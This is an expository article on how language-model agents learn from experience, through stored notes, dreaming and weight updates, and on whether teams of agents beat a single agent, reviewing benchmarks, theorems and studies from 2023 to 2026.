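Some harnesses avoid the search by loading important notes automatically. Claude Code puts the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its main memory file into every new session. But a wrong note then affects every session. Models also follow long instruction files less reliably, according to Claude Code's documentation. Dreaming can keep the memory file short by moving details elsewhere and leaving links to them.

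Some evidence of transfer has appeared since 2023. *CLIN* (2023) describes an agent from the Allen Institute for AI that wrote lessons for itself while doing simulated science experiments, such as growing a plant. The lessons raised its first-attempt score by four points in new surroundings and 13 points on new kinds of task. Further practice added another 17 and seven points, respectively. Recalling old tasks would not fully explain the gain on new ones, but all the tasks took place in the same simulated world, with the same basic actions.

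The method with the highest overall gain does not necessarily transfer best to new conditions. Most tasks in Continual Learning Bench change partway through, and Asawa and colleagues measured the gain on the first problem after each change separately from the gain on later problems, when the agent had already received feedback on the new conditions. GPT-5.4 with its full history gained almost nothing on those first problems. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad carried over the most, although it had done worse than full history overall. Perhaps writing notes forced the model to state what its experiences had in common, while a complete record let it copy recent cases.

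Later benchmarks focus on transfer. *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) gives an agent two basic tasks in a physical setting, then a harder one that combines them. It compares agents that keep their history with agents that write down skills. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes AgentCL, which uses controlled sequences of coding, research and reasoning tasks to test whether an agent can combine what it learned in several of them.

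By the learning test, agents with stored memory clearly do better than the same agents without it. The evidence that their lead keeps growing is weaker. In sales forecasting, Sonnet 4.6 gained most of its lead by the third problem and then held it, so it seems to have learned how a particular market works more than how to forecast better. Asawa and colleagues also start each domain with an empty memory, so their results can't show whether experience with databases would help an agent work with radio scans.

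The habits that should help in every domain, such as testing a guess before recording it, came either from newer models or from instructions that people wrote. Anthropic reports one exception, in which Claude worked out such a method itself. Several agents had been overwriting one another's entries in a shared table of contract terms, and a legal brief based on their wiki covered only 41 of 57 required facts. After reflecting on the failure, Claude rewrote the instructions so that one agent handled each contract and quoted its terms word for word. The next brief covered more of the facts, but it concerned the same contracts, so the new method has not been tested on different ones.

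## Learning that changes the model itself

Notes affect an agent only when the harness puts them into the context window. Training changes the weights, which take part in every call. If $\theta$ stands for the weights and $L$ for the model's error on some examples, one training step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta).$$

The gradient $\nabla L$ measures how the error changes with each weight, and the step size $\eta$ keeps each change small. Developers repeat this update many times before release and then freeze the weights. Some researchers think an agent must keep training on its own experience after release to learn as people do.

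*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes the trade-offs between storing what an agent learns in notes and training it into the model's weights. If an agent has noted that the log-in server runs on Tokyo time, anyone can read, correct or delete the note. Once training has spread that fact across many weights, it is hard to find or remove. But the model can then use the fact without searching for it, and may apply what it learned to cases unlike the original one. In Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the computer scientist Yejin Choi warns that safety tests done before release may no longer be valid for a model that keeps training.

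### Why new training damages old abilities

Suppose a tiny model predicts $ax_1 + bx_2$. It has learned that the input (1, 1) should give 2, with $a = b = 1$. We now train it on one new example, in which (1, 0) should give 3. Because $x_2$ is zero, training changes only $a$, which rises to 3. The model now gets the new example right but outputs 4 for the old one instead of 2.

Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. The tiny model could have stored both facts, since $a = 3$ and $b = -1$ satisfy both, but nothing in the new example pointed towards that solution. Large models have the same problem despite having far more room. Transformer reports that researchers first saw this forgetting in small networks more than 35 years ago, and that larger language models may even forget more than smaller ones.

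Mixing old examples with the new ones solves the toy problem, and developers do the same with language models. They need to have kept the old data, though, and each update costs more as the data accumulate. Another common method, *low-rank adaptation* or LoRA, freezes the original weights $W$ and trains a small addition to them:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. $B$ and $A$ are long, thin tables, and if each is 128 numbers wide, they contain about one million weights in total. Removing this *adapter* restores the old model exactly. While the adapter is in use, it can still interfere with old abilities, and Transformer reports that it handles small updates much better than large changes of skill.

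### Networks that stop learning

A network can also become harder to train. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues studied this *loss of plasticity* by training networks on thousands of small tasks in a row, each requiring the network to tell two kinds of picture apart. They scored networks only on the current task, so forgetting earlier tasks did not lower the scores. In one case from *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a simple linear model.

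Part of the cause is that units in the network die. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If its weights drift until this happens for every example, its gradient is also zero, so ordinary training can't make it active again.

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, *continual backpropagation*, replaces a few of the least useful units as training goes on. Their 2024 article in *Nature*, *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, describes the procedure. After each ordinary training step, the algorithm does the following:

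1. It updates a running score for every hidden unit $i$,
$$u_i \leftarrow \beta u_i + (1-\beta)\,|h_i| \sum_k |w_{ik}|,$$
where $h_i$ is the unit's output, the $w_{ik}$ are the weights that carry it to the next layer, and $\beta$ sets how slowly the score changes. A unit scores low if it is usually silent or if the next layer mostly ignores it.
2. It sets aside units younger than a minimum age, which haven't had time to become useful.
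3. It picks the lowest-scoring of the remaining units, at a very low rate. With 1,000 eligible units and a rate of one in 100,000 per step, it replaces one unit every 100 steps.
4. It gives each replaced unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the new unit has no effect until training finds a use for it.

Networks trained this way kept learning about as well as before over thousands of new tasks. Ordinary training starts with random weights, and this method keeps adding a little of that randomness as training continues.

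But continual backpropagation does nothing to prevent forgetting, and might make it worse. A unit that was essential last month but is idle today has a low score, so the algorithm may recycle it. A language model that learned for years would need to avoid both forgetting and losing its ability to learn, and fixing one problem can worsen the other. The networks in these experiments were also far smaller than a language model.

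### Google's "sleep" method

Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, try to protect old knowledge by giving new knowledge its own weights. (An unrelated paper by Lee, McLeish and colleagues, also called *Language Models Need Sleep*, has a model convert its recent context into persistent weights before clearing it.)

The design builds on an earlier Google model called Hope, in which some blocks of weights change often and others rarely. Suppose a fast block changes every 1,000 steps and a slow block every 10,000. Each change to the fast block may overwrite something it has just learned, so the model first "sleeps", meaning that it stops taking in new data and copies that knowledge to the slow block:

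1. *Compute.* It works out the fast block's new weights but does not apply them yet.
2. *Consolidate.* It adds a small set of new weights, similar to a LoRA adapter, to the slow block. It then trains only these, so that the model with the new fast weights behaves as the model did before:
$$\min_{A,B}\; \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[D\bigl(p_{\text{before}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{after}}(\cdot \mid x; A, B)\bigr)\right].$$
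$D$ measures how far apart the two versions' predictions are. The training text comes from the model itself, and a further reward encourages the new version to continue passages as the old one would.
3. *Update.* It applies the new fast weights, clears the small additions left in the fast block by earlier sleeps, and switches on the new ones in the slow block.

In the *dreaming* stage that follows, the model writes practice texts about recent material and trains on them, unlike Anthropic's dreaming, which rewrites files. The model produces several candidates, keeps the most promising along with a few random ones, and trains a separate copy of itself on each. A text earns a reward if the copy trained on it then does better on a test.

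The experiment that most directly addressed forgetting had models learn to translate Manchu and Kalamang, two languages absent from their training. A model using plain in-context learning lost most of its gains when it studied the languages one after the other. The version with the most consolidation stages did nearly as well as when it learned each language separately, while a model trained with ordinary fine-tuning forgot at least one of them. This is good evidence for the method, though learning two languages is a short sequence of tasks compared with a year of work.

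Behrouz and colleagues also tested whether a model could answer questions about a passage it had studied but could no longer see. Accuracy rose from 31.9% without studying to 48.9% with the full method, compared with 46.7% for SEAL, an earlier method that also has the model write its own training texts. Without dreaming, in which the model writes practice texts, accuracy was 35.7%, so most of the gain came from those texts. On ARC puzzles, which require inferring a rule from a few coloured grids, the method scored 80% and SEAL 72.5%. That test had only eight puzzles, chosen from those known to be solvable, so the difference is less than one puzzle.

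The models in these experiments had at most about eight billion weights. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Google's earlier work of this kind was probably just making the model forget a little less. He thinks a system that learned like a person would also have to collect its own training data and work out what problem it was facing. Dreaming partly meets the first requirement, but people still supplied the material to study and the test that scored each dream.

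### Notes against weights on unseen puzzles

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) directly compared learning through notes with learning through weight updates. The learner, Qwen3.5-9B, a model with nine billion weights, worked through 200 ARC puzzles based on 25 rules. Each rule appeared eight times, always with a new grid, so the learner could reuse a saved rule but not a saved answer. It could request worked examples for a penalty, and wrong answers were also penalized. The researchers then froze the learner and tested it on 100 puzzles with rules it had not seen.

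A stronger model, GLM-5.3 Flash, served as a teacher for training the weights. The teacher read a page of playing advice that the learner never saw, then wrote what it would have done in each situation the learner reached. Training adjusted a LoRA adapter until the learner's replies resembled the teacher's.

The table gives the percentage of unseen puzzles solved:

| What the learner kept | Before the 200 puzzles | After |
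|---|---|---|
| Its own notes | 16.5 | 15.5 |
| Its own notes, with expert guidance | 24.8 | 23.0 |
| The teacher's notes | 16.5 | 18.5 |
| The teacher's notes, with expert guidance for both | 24.8 | 20.5 |
| One program per rule, without the agent harness | 28.5 | 32.6 |
| Changed weights | 19.2 | 49.0 |

Only weight training made a large difference. After it, the model solved between 47 and 52 puzzles in each of four test runs. Any change from notes or programs could have been due to chance.

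Part of the gain came from learning to use the harness. The untrained model solved 31 unseen puzzles in a plain loop without tools but only 18 inside the harness, often because its replies contained no action that the harness could read. About 12 of the 30 points gained in training therefore only restored what the model could already do. The page of advice explains some of the rest. The untrained model solved between 22 and 33 puzzles per run when it read that page. The trained model did better than the untrained model had done either in the plain loop or with the advice, so it had also learned something about solving the puzzles.

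These results are weaker evidence against notes in general than they first appear. All the puzzles draw on a shared stock of basic operations, such as shifting objects or filling cells, and a good set of notes would have recorded those. The learners instead saved general advice or whole programs for particular rules. GLM-5.3 Flash, keeping its own notes in the same harness, wrote down a rule for every task, but the harness showed it only six notes at a time, chosen without using any information about the coming task. As a result, it received the right rule on only 40 of 154 occasions. Still, over repeated runs its notes reduced what it spent on unseen puzzles by about 8%, a small but probably real gain.

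The budgets were also very unequal. Weight training took 263 hours of GPU time and cost about $1,250, including the teacher's replies. Of its 177 rounds, 152 changed nothing. The training text was 21.3 million tokens long, 162 times as much as the learner's context window could hold.

The learner also needed a teacher to do this. When Lenton and colleagues trained it only on whether it had won, it stalled after a few early successes. When they trained it to imitate a version of itself that could see the teacher's move, it often ended up worse than before training. The successful method is more like an apprenticeship than learning from experience, and the strongest models have no stronger model to learn from. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an agent that edited its own weights on four successive nights without collapsing, but the share of unfamiliar tasks it finished within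 40 steps rose only from 36.5% to 40.0%.

Lenton and colleagues also trained one shared model on the work of several users, each with their own 25 rules. On unseen puzzles, training with one user cut the model's spending by 29%, and training with two cut it by 40%. If each solved puzzle cost as much as before, that would put its success rate at roughly 60%. Training with four users did no better at first, but retraining on all their data at once raised the saving to 46%. More users brought both more data and more varied data, so the experiment can't show which helped.

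### Is on-the-job learning the main obstacle?

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (June 2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that employees are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and improve with practice, which language models don't do. He compared teaching a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written instructions, which would never be good enough. But he thought that if copies of a model worked in every part of the economy and pooled what they learned, they might quickly become a superintelligence, even without better algorithms.

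Patel has since become more cautious about how big that step would be. In December 2025 he wrote that AI companies would probably release something they called continual learning within a year, but that learning on the job as well as people do might take another five to ten years. He expected progress to be gradual, and he didn't expect the first company to get there to gain a runaway lead.

Sutton has argued with David Silver for an "era of experience" in AI. *The Big World Hypothesis and its Ramifications for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which he wrote with Khurram Javed, makes a more general case. It starts from the claim that the world is vastly bigger than any agent in it. No agent can store the right action for every situation, so it has to use its limited capacity for what matters now and reuse that capacity when its situation changes. Someone crossing a continent with room for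 only one map should keep replacing it, even if the landscape never changes. Javed and Sutton think larger computers don't remove this need, because the world also contains all the other computers.

This is a good argument against an agent that never updates anything, but it doesn't show that the agent must update its weights. An agent that rewrites its notes also replaces the map. Javed and Sutton's conclusion applies to the weights only if notes can't hold what needs updating.

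Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks they often can. In August 2025, he replied to Patel that developers should give models more context and keep scaling the systems around them, and that this would produce "something indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free". On this view, lasting memory is an engineering problem, and AI systems don't have to learn the way humans do, just as aeroplanes don't have to flap their wings.

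Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in the same month that his company had some evidence that continual learning was less difficult than it seemed. On Patel's podcast in February 2026, he said it might not be a barrier at all, because broad training and long context windows could achieve most of what people wanted from it. His colleague Sholto Douglas made a more testable claim, that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026. Amodei and Douglas may know of unpublished Anthropic results, but they also work for a company that sells these models.

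### Do the weights have to change?

By the learning test, it doesn't matter where an agent keeps what it has learned, because the test compares behaviour. Let $f_\theta(x)$ be the model's response to a task $x$, and $\theta'$ the weights it would have after training on its experience. Lambert needs there to be some stored memory $m$ for which

$$f_\theta(m, x) \approx f_{\theta'}(x)$$

on every task that matters. The agent must also be able to write $m$, find the relevant part of it, and fit that part in the context window.

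For facts and explicit rules, this seems achievable, and notes may do better. *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026) compares training the weights with improving the harness's written rules in a simulated airline office. Training raised success at working out baggage allowances from 15.0% to 17.5%, while improving the rules raised it to 42.5%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to training, because the formula was already in the model's context during training and the model never needed to memorise it. But it also shows why a company would rather keep such a rule in a file.

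Skills are a harder case. *SIA* (2026) claims that weight updates taught a model patterns that no change to the harness had produced. In one example, from a biology task, the trained model began rounding its estimates to whole numbers and removing negative ones, because a cell can't contain a fractional or negative number of molecules. But that rule fits in one sentence, so a note could have contained it, even though none of the harness changes had included it.

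Lenton and colleagues' page of advice gives a rough idea of how much of a learned skill can be put into words. Reading it saved the untrained learner 9% of its spending on unseen puzzles, and weight training saved a further 19%, so the page provided about a third of the benefit. A better page might provide more, though Patel would presumably say that some of the rest, like playing the saxophone, can't be learned by reading. The universality proofs suggest that a suitable $m$ exists for almost anything a program can do, but they don't guarantee that it is short, easy to find or quick to follow.

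I therefore don't think human-like learning requires weight changes by definition, but it may require them in practice if some skills involve too many small adjustments to write down. The best evidence for this so far comes from one experiment that used a small model, a stronger teacher and rather poor notes.

Patel would struggle to explain a frozen model that used its own notes to learn a job its training data did not cover, and that kept passing the learning test for months. The result would be even harder for him to explain if a copy whose weights were trained on the same experience did no better. Javed and Sutton could accept that result, since the notes would still be changing. They would find it harder to explain a system that stopped updating its notes and its weights but still kept up for years as its job changed.

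Lambert and Amodei's view would be hard to defend if a frontier model stopped improving even with accurate, well-organised notes in its context window, but kept improving when its weights were trained on the same experience. The test would need to put the right notes directly in the window, because otherwise they could blame the failure on the search for notes. Lenton and colleagues' experiment suggests that this happens in a model with nine billion weights, but small models are often bad at using notes, and a frontier model might not be.

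Patel's claim about copies needs a separate test. One model would learn from 1,000 workplaces and another from a single workplace, with the same total amount of experience. If the first model did no better than the second in a workplace new to both, pooling experience would only be a way to collect data faster.

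## Many agents compared with one

Several copies of a language model can work on the same task at once. The harness starts the agents, gives each its own context window and passes text between them. To find out whether the group adds anything, we need to compare it with a single agent that has the same tools and amount of computation.

### Four kinds of team

Suppose an investor asks whether a merger is likely to go ahead. A single agent would search the news, read the companies' official filings and write a report, keeping everything it found in one context window. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared this kind of agent with four kinds of team:

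- *Independent.* Several agents research the question separately. The harness puts their findings together without checking one against another.
- *Centralised.* A lead agent, called the *orchestrator*, assigns the news to one agent, the filings to another and the effects on the business to a third. It checks their findings, can ask for more work, and writes the answer.
- *Decentralised.* There is no leader. The agents read one another's findings and discuss them for several rounds until they reach a consensus.
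- *Hybrid.* An orchestrator divides up the work, but the agents can also send messages to each other.

All four teams used more turns of reasoning than the single agent, which averaged 7.2. The independent team averaged 11.4, the decentralised team 26.1, the centralised team 27.7 and the hybrid team 44.3.

### Ten calls against one

Five agents that discuss a question for two rounds make ten calls to the model. If the group does better than a single call, the discussion may have helped, or the improvement may come only from the extra calls. In *self-consistency*, which uses extra calls without discussion, the model answers the same question several times and the harness takes the most common answer.

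In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) reanalyses an experiment by Choi and colleagues that separates the effect of making several attempts from the effect of discussing them. Averaged over 14 pairs of model and benchmark, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate between five agents 71.5%, and a vote on the answers those five agents gave before debating 74.7%. Voting on five attempts therefore added 7.7 points to the accuracy of a single answer, and the debate then lost 3.2 of them, leaving a net gain of 4.5.

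Sajjadi Mohammadabadi credits a gain to teamwork only if the team beats a baseline that used at least as many resources. If a baseline does just as well as the team with no more resources, that is enough to rule out such a gain. The vote in Choi and colleagues' experiment needed no more resources than the debate, because it used only the debate's first round.

A fair vote may need many more answers than the team has members, because agents in a debate also have to read each other's messages. Let $K$ be the number of agents, $T$ the number of rounds, and $r$ the share of a call's tokens that the model writes instead of reads. If each agent rereads only the latest messages, the debate uses as many tokens as

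$$k = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)r$$

separate answers. With five agents, two rounds and $r = 0.5$, that comes to 20. We should therefore compare the debate with a vote among 20 answers if we want to give both sides the same number of tokens.

Many published comparisons test a team of agents only against a single answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single answer and the study also reported a stronger baseline that used several answers. In 53 of them, the team did not beat the stronger baseline.

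### Large gains in finance and large losses in Minecraft

Kim and colleagues ran the largest controlled comparison of agents that use tools. They tested nine models on six benchmarks, except that one model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks. With five arrangements for each, that made 260 configurations. The table gives the single agent's success rate and the relative change when a team did the same work:

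| Task | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Searching the web | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Command-line jobs | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |

The finance questions are easy to divide. One agent can study the filings while another studies the news, and neither has to wait for the other. The centralised team raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%.

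The Minecraft tasks are short sequences in which each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone onto the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to handle the recipe, another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third to craft the wall. Only the third job was necessary, and the messages between the agents used part of the budget.

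Decentralised teams did a little better than single agents on web searches (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%). Across all benchmarks and types of team, the average change was −0.3%, so teams are a poor default, though they can work very well on the right task.

Kim and colleagues also conclude that adding agents stops helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. The table fits this fairly well. The benefit shrinks partly because there is less room to improve. If a single agent succeeds 90% of the time, a team can do at most about 11% better in relative terms.

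The statistical evidence for the threshold is weaker than it first appears. In the main regression, extra agents helped less on tasks where the single agent already did well, but this effect was no longer significant once Kim and colleagues accounted for their data coming from only six benchmarks. They cite another coefficient that remained significant as confirmation, but it shows only that systems in general score higher on tasks where a single agent scores higher. Better support comes from the two coding and command-line benchmarks, where the 45% rule fitted 94% of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, though each benchmark had only 20 tasks.

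Their regression correctly predicts the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations left out of the fitting, compared with 20% for guessing. Those configurations came from the same six benchmarks as the data used to fit it, so the 87% doesn't measure how well it would predict the best arrangement for a new kind of work.

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, while centralised teams limit this to 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the tokens in the agents' records. Their simpler measure, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, was only about 1.1 to 1.3.

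The paper is also unclear about how the budgets were equalised. One passage describes an equal maximum number of iterations, and others describe an equal number of reasoning tokens, averaging 4,800 per trial. If the tokens were equal, the single agent had about 670 for each turn and the hybrid team about 110. Some of the losses might therefore disappear with a larger budget, since a team needs tokens for its messages before it can do much else.

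### Votes, debates and mixtures

In a student workshop paper, *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) found a small advantage for teams on questions that don't need tools. They gave Llama 3.1, with 70 billion weights, 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Besides votes and debates, they tested a *mixture of agents*, in which several copies of the model write answers, further copies read all of those answers and write improved ones, and a last copy combines the results.

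A single answer with written reasoning was right 64.3% of the time. With at most about 20 times as much computation, the best accuracy was 68.7% for voting, 70.0% for debate and 71.4% for the mixture. Voting stopped improving at around ten answers, while the mixture was still improving at the largest size tested. A model that repeatedly revised its own answer did worse than one that answered once.

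Debate beat voting by only 1.3 points, and the mixture beat it by only 2.7. With 1,000 questions, chance can move each score by nearly three points in either direction, although the comparison is somewhat more precise because every method answered the same questions. Wunderlich and colleagues also picked the best of many debate and mixture settings, which makes it more likely that luck raised those scores.

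Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested debate on the same benchmark with a different model and found that it scored 1.5 points lower than a vote using the same number of tokens. The two studies may disagree partly because Wunderlich and colleagues estimated computing time instead of counting tokens. A model processes the tokens it reads all at once but writes new ones one at a time, so reading other agents' messages adds proportionally less to computing time than to the token count.

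Discussion can lower accuracy when agents change right answers to wrong ones. Let $p$ be the share of agents with the right answer, $a$ the chance that a wrong agent becomes right during a round, and $b$ the chance that a right agent becomes wrong. The share changes in each round by

$$\Delta p = (1-p)\,a - p\,b,$$

which is zero at $p^* = a/(a+b)$. If $a$ is 20% and $b$ is 10%, the group heads towards 67% accuracy wherever it starts. A group that starts at 50% rises to 55% after one round, while a group that starts at 80% falls to 76%.

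This could help explain why discussion helps weak agents more than good ones. But the calculation treats $a$ and $b$ as fixed, whereas better models probably correct more mistakes and abandon fewer right answers. The rates may also depend on how many agents already agree.

A group can also give its weaker members too much influence. Infobae's *Los equipos de agentes de IA logran más resultados que uno solo* (2026) describes a study from Emory and Stanford in which teams of agents did worse than their best member, even when the researchers told them who the expert was. The agents tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's, and larger teams did this more.

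### Why a message can't add information

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to win. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything in the single agent's context window, and $M$ a message that an agent writes from $C$. The *mutual information* $I(Y;C)$ measures how much knowing $C$ reduces our uncertainty about $Y$. We can work out what $C$ and $M$ together reveal about $Y$ in either order:

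$$I(Y;C) + I(Y;M \mid C) = I(Y;M) + I(Y;C \mid M).$$

The second term on the left is zero, because a message written from $C$ has nothing to add once we know $C$. The last term on the right can't be negative. Therefore

$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M).$$

If one agent reads a 200-page filing and sends another a one-page summary, the summary may omit the clause that decides the merger, and it can't contain a relevant fact that was missing from the filing. This follows from the data-processing inequality, which also explains why an agent can't learn new facts by rereading its own text.

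Tran and Kiela also put the argument in terms of errors. An agent with the full context could write the same message, ignore everything else, and do whatever the receiving agent would have done. Its lowest achievable error rate is therefore no higher than the receiver's.

Tran and Kiela tested this on questions that require several facts in sequence, using four models and five kinds of team. Each system had the same budget of *thinking tokens*, which count reasoning but not the prompt or final answer. They report that the single agent was best or statistically tied for best at every budget except the smallest. With 100 tokens, debates averaged 37.0% and the single agent 29.0%, but neither had room for useful reasoning. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0%, debates 38.0% and agents working in sequence 37.6%.

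Gemini 2.5 Pro did not fit the pattern as well. On one set of questions, with a budget of 500 tokens, it scored 66.0% in a multi-agent debate and 60.0% as a single agent. Tran and Kiela found that equal budgets didn't guarantee equal amounts of reasoning, because a single call to Gemini often stopped well before it reached its budget, while a team's several calls together produced more visible reasoning.

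The inequality describes what an ideal reader of $C$ could achieve, but language models can miss a relevant passage in the middle of a long text or confuse it with something similar. According to The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute*, structured teams beat the single agent when Tran and Kiela heavily corrupted the input, and teams also helped weaker models more. A summary can't contain more relevant information than the original, but it can make that information easier for the next agent to use.

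### Long contexts and handoffs

In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) calculate when splitting a long job among several agents is worth it. In their model, a single agent makes more mistakes as its context fills up. A series of agents can avoid this because each starts with a fresh context window, but each handoff may lose something important.

In one example, an agent checks a ledger one transaction at a time. The task description takes 1,000 tokens and each transaction adds 400. The chance of a mistake is about 1% for the first transaction, 5% for the 22nd and 19% for the 100th. If a new agent takes over, it starts with the task description and a 300-token summary, but the handoff has roughly a 2% chance of causing a failure.

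On these figures, a single agent has an 84% chance of completing ten transactions without a mistake, and two agents handling five each have an 85% chance. With 100 transactions, a single agent would succeed about once in 49,000 attempts, while a series of 20 agents would succeed 16% of the time.

Anchan and Sen chose those numbers for illustration, but they also tested the model on a real ledger task. They measured how quickly a single agent's accuracy fell and how much a handoff lowered performance, then used these figures to predict that a series of agents would overtake the single agent at ten steps. In runs of 20, 50 and 100 steps, the series outperformed the single agent every time, and its success rate was within nine percentage points of the prediction. They didn't run anything shorter than 20 steps, so the predicted crossover at ten is untested. The test also covered only one task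 and one language model.

This advantage comes from the fresh context window, and a single agent can also get one by compacting its conversation. The models that Brösamle and Eckstein trained to solve Sudokus did this when they continued from their own summaries. In both cases, a model reads a short text about earlier work and continues it, so it makes little difference whether we call it a new agent.

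Anchan and Sen also examine a theorem by Tang and colleagues that seems to contradict Tran and Kiela. It describes a task by its *depth* $d$, the number of steps in sequence, and its *width* $w$, which makes each step harder. If $u$ is the chance of success at a step of width one, a single agent completes the task with probability

$$S_{\text{single}} = (u^w)^d.$$

In the team, $N$ agents attempt each step separately, and an aggregator chooses the right answer with probability $r$ if at least one of them has it:

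$$S_{\text{team}} = \left[r\left(1-(1-u^w)^N\right)\right]^d.$$

Suppose one agent succeeds at a step 90% of the time, and a team has three such agents and an aggregator with $r = 0.98$. The team then succeeds at a step 97.9% of the time. Over ten steps, the single agent completes 35% of tasks and the team 81%. Over 50 steps, the figures are 0.5% and 35%. The ratio of the team's success rate to the single agent's grows without limit as tasks get deeper, but levels off as tasks get wider.

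The team's lead depends on the aggregator. If $r$ were 0.90, the team would succeed at slightly fewer than 90% of steps and would fall further behind the single agent as tasks got longer. Even with the better aggregator, the ratio can be misleading. The team would finish a 500-step task far more often than the single agent, but only about once in 40,000 attempts, which is too rare to be useful.

The two theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions. Tran and Kiela give the team and the single agent the same thinking budget, while Tang and colleagues allow the team $N$ attempts at each step and the single agent only one. A single agent that tried each step $N$ times and chose among its answers would gain in the same way.

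Tang and colleagues' formula also assumes that agents make mistakes independently, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If each copy fails 10% of the time and half of those failures have a cause that affects every copy, adding copies can't reduce the failure rate below 5%. Anchan and Sen show that many parallel attempts beat one long attempt only if the long attempt's error rate is higher than this shared failure rate.

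Splitting a task into tiny steps can work very well when no information is lost between them. Anchan and Sen cite work by Meyerson and colleagues, whose agents made no errors in completing a million-step Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which the player moves discs between pegs. Each agent saw only what it needed for one move, and several agents voted on that move until one answer led by a set margin. A short message can fully describe the position of the discs, but not a week's work on a large piece of software.

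### When each agent knows something different

Tran and Kiela's argument assumes that the single agent has all the information that the team has. A team can clearly know more if its members have different documents, sensors or access rights. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi states the condition exactly. If $X_{\text{shared}}$ is what every agent sees and $X_1, \dots, X_K$ are their private pieces of evidence, messages can add information about the answer only if

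$$I(Y; X_1, \dots, X_K \mid X_{\text{shared}}) > 0.$$

He considers the private evidence together because pieces of it can be useless on their own. For example, suppose three agents each see one light, which is equally likely to be on or off, and must decide whether the number of lights that are on is odd. The observations of one or two agents don't help, but all three together determine the answer.

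A single agent that saw all three lights would do just as well. Anchan and Sen cite a proof by Ao and colleagues that no team can beat an ideal central decision-maker with the same information. A team therefore has an advantage from divided information only when one agent can't have it all, perhaps because it wouldn't fit in a context window or because two companies won't share their files.

Current agents often fail to use what the others know. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave each agent part of the evidence for a multiple-choice decision and let them debate. The debating agents did better than agents that had a smaller budget and voted without communicating. But they did worse than agents that received messages with unrelated content, and worse than random guessing among the four options. This was one experiment with one model, but it shows why a group can decide badly even when its members together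 have the right evidence.

Researchers from NTT Research and Harvard University used the *Flag Game*, in which each agent sees part of a national flag and the group has to name the country. Mreža's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?*, a Croatian report on the research, gives the best group size as 16. Smaller groups don't see enough of the flag, while larger ones split into camps whose members keep confirming one another's guesses. This number probably depends on the game.

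destinationCRM's *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?* reports that the same researchers found groups with different kinds of model beat groups with only one kind. We would expect this if different models make different mistakes. But variety is less useful if it means replacing strong agents with weaker ones. Kim and colleagues found that centralised teams with a mixture of models scored 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made up only of the strong model.

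Teams also need to coordinate, and agents that are good at a task are not necessarily good at coordinating. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the computer scientist Diyi Yang says that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when they share work in pairs. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* describes a test of eight models in which agents had instructions to help one another and could do so without losing anything themselves. The more capable models did not reliably cooperate more.

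According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"*, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that earlier reasoning models had learned to work alone, and that messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. OpenAI now sometimes trains models alongside other agents, with a shared goal and tools for sending messages. Kim and colleagues' results, and others from 2025 models, may therefore underestimate what newer teams of agents can do.

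### Societies inside and between models

Evans and colleagues think these difficulties call for better organisation. They trace earlier leaps in intelligence to new social arrangements, and point out that primate intelligence increased with the size of social groups, not with the difficulty of the habitat. They expect AI to advance through agents that take on defined roles. A courtroom can work with different people because everyone knows what a judge or a lawyer does, and Evans and colleagues want similar institutions for agents.

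They see the beginnings of such a society in the debates that single reasoning models generate. Evans, Agüera y Arcas and others studied these debates in DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B and found that amplifying them made the models more accurate, so the debates seem to be a cause of the better answers.

Nobody had trained the models to argue with themselves, but Evans and colleagues report that the models did so more often when reinforcement learning rewarded them only for correct answers. This is good evidence that considering a problem from several sides helps language models reason.

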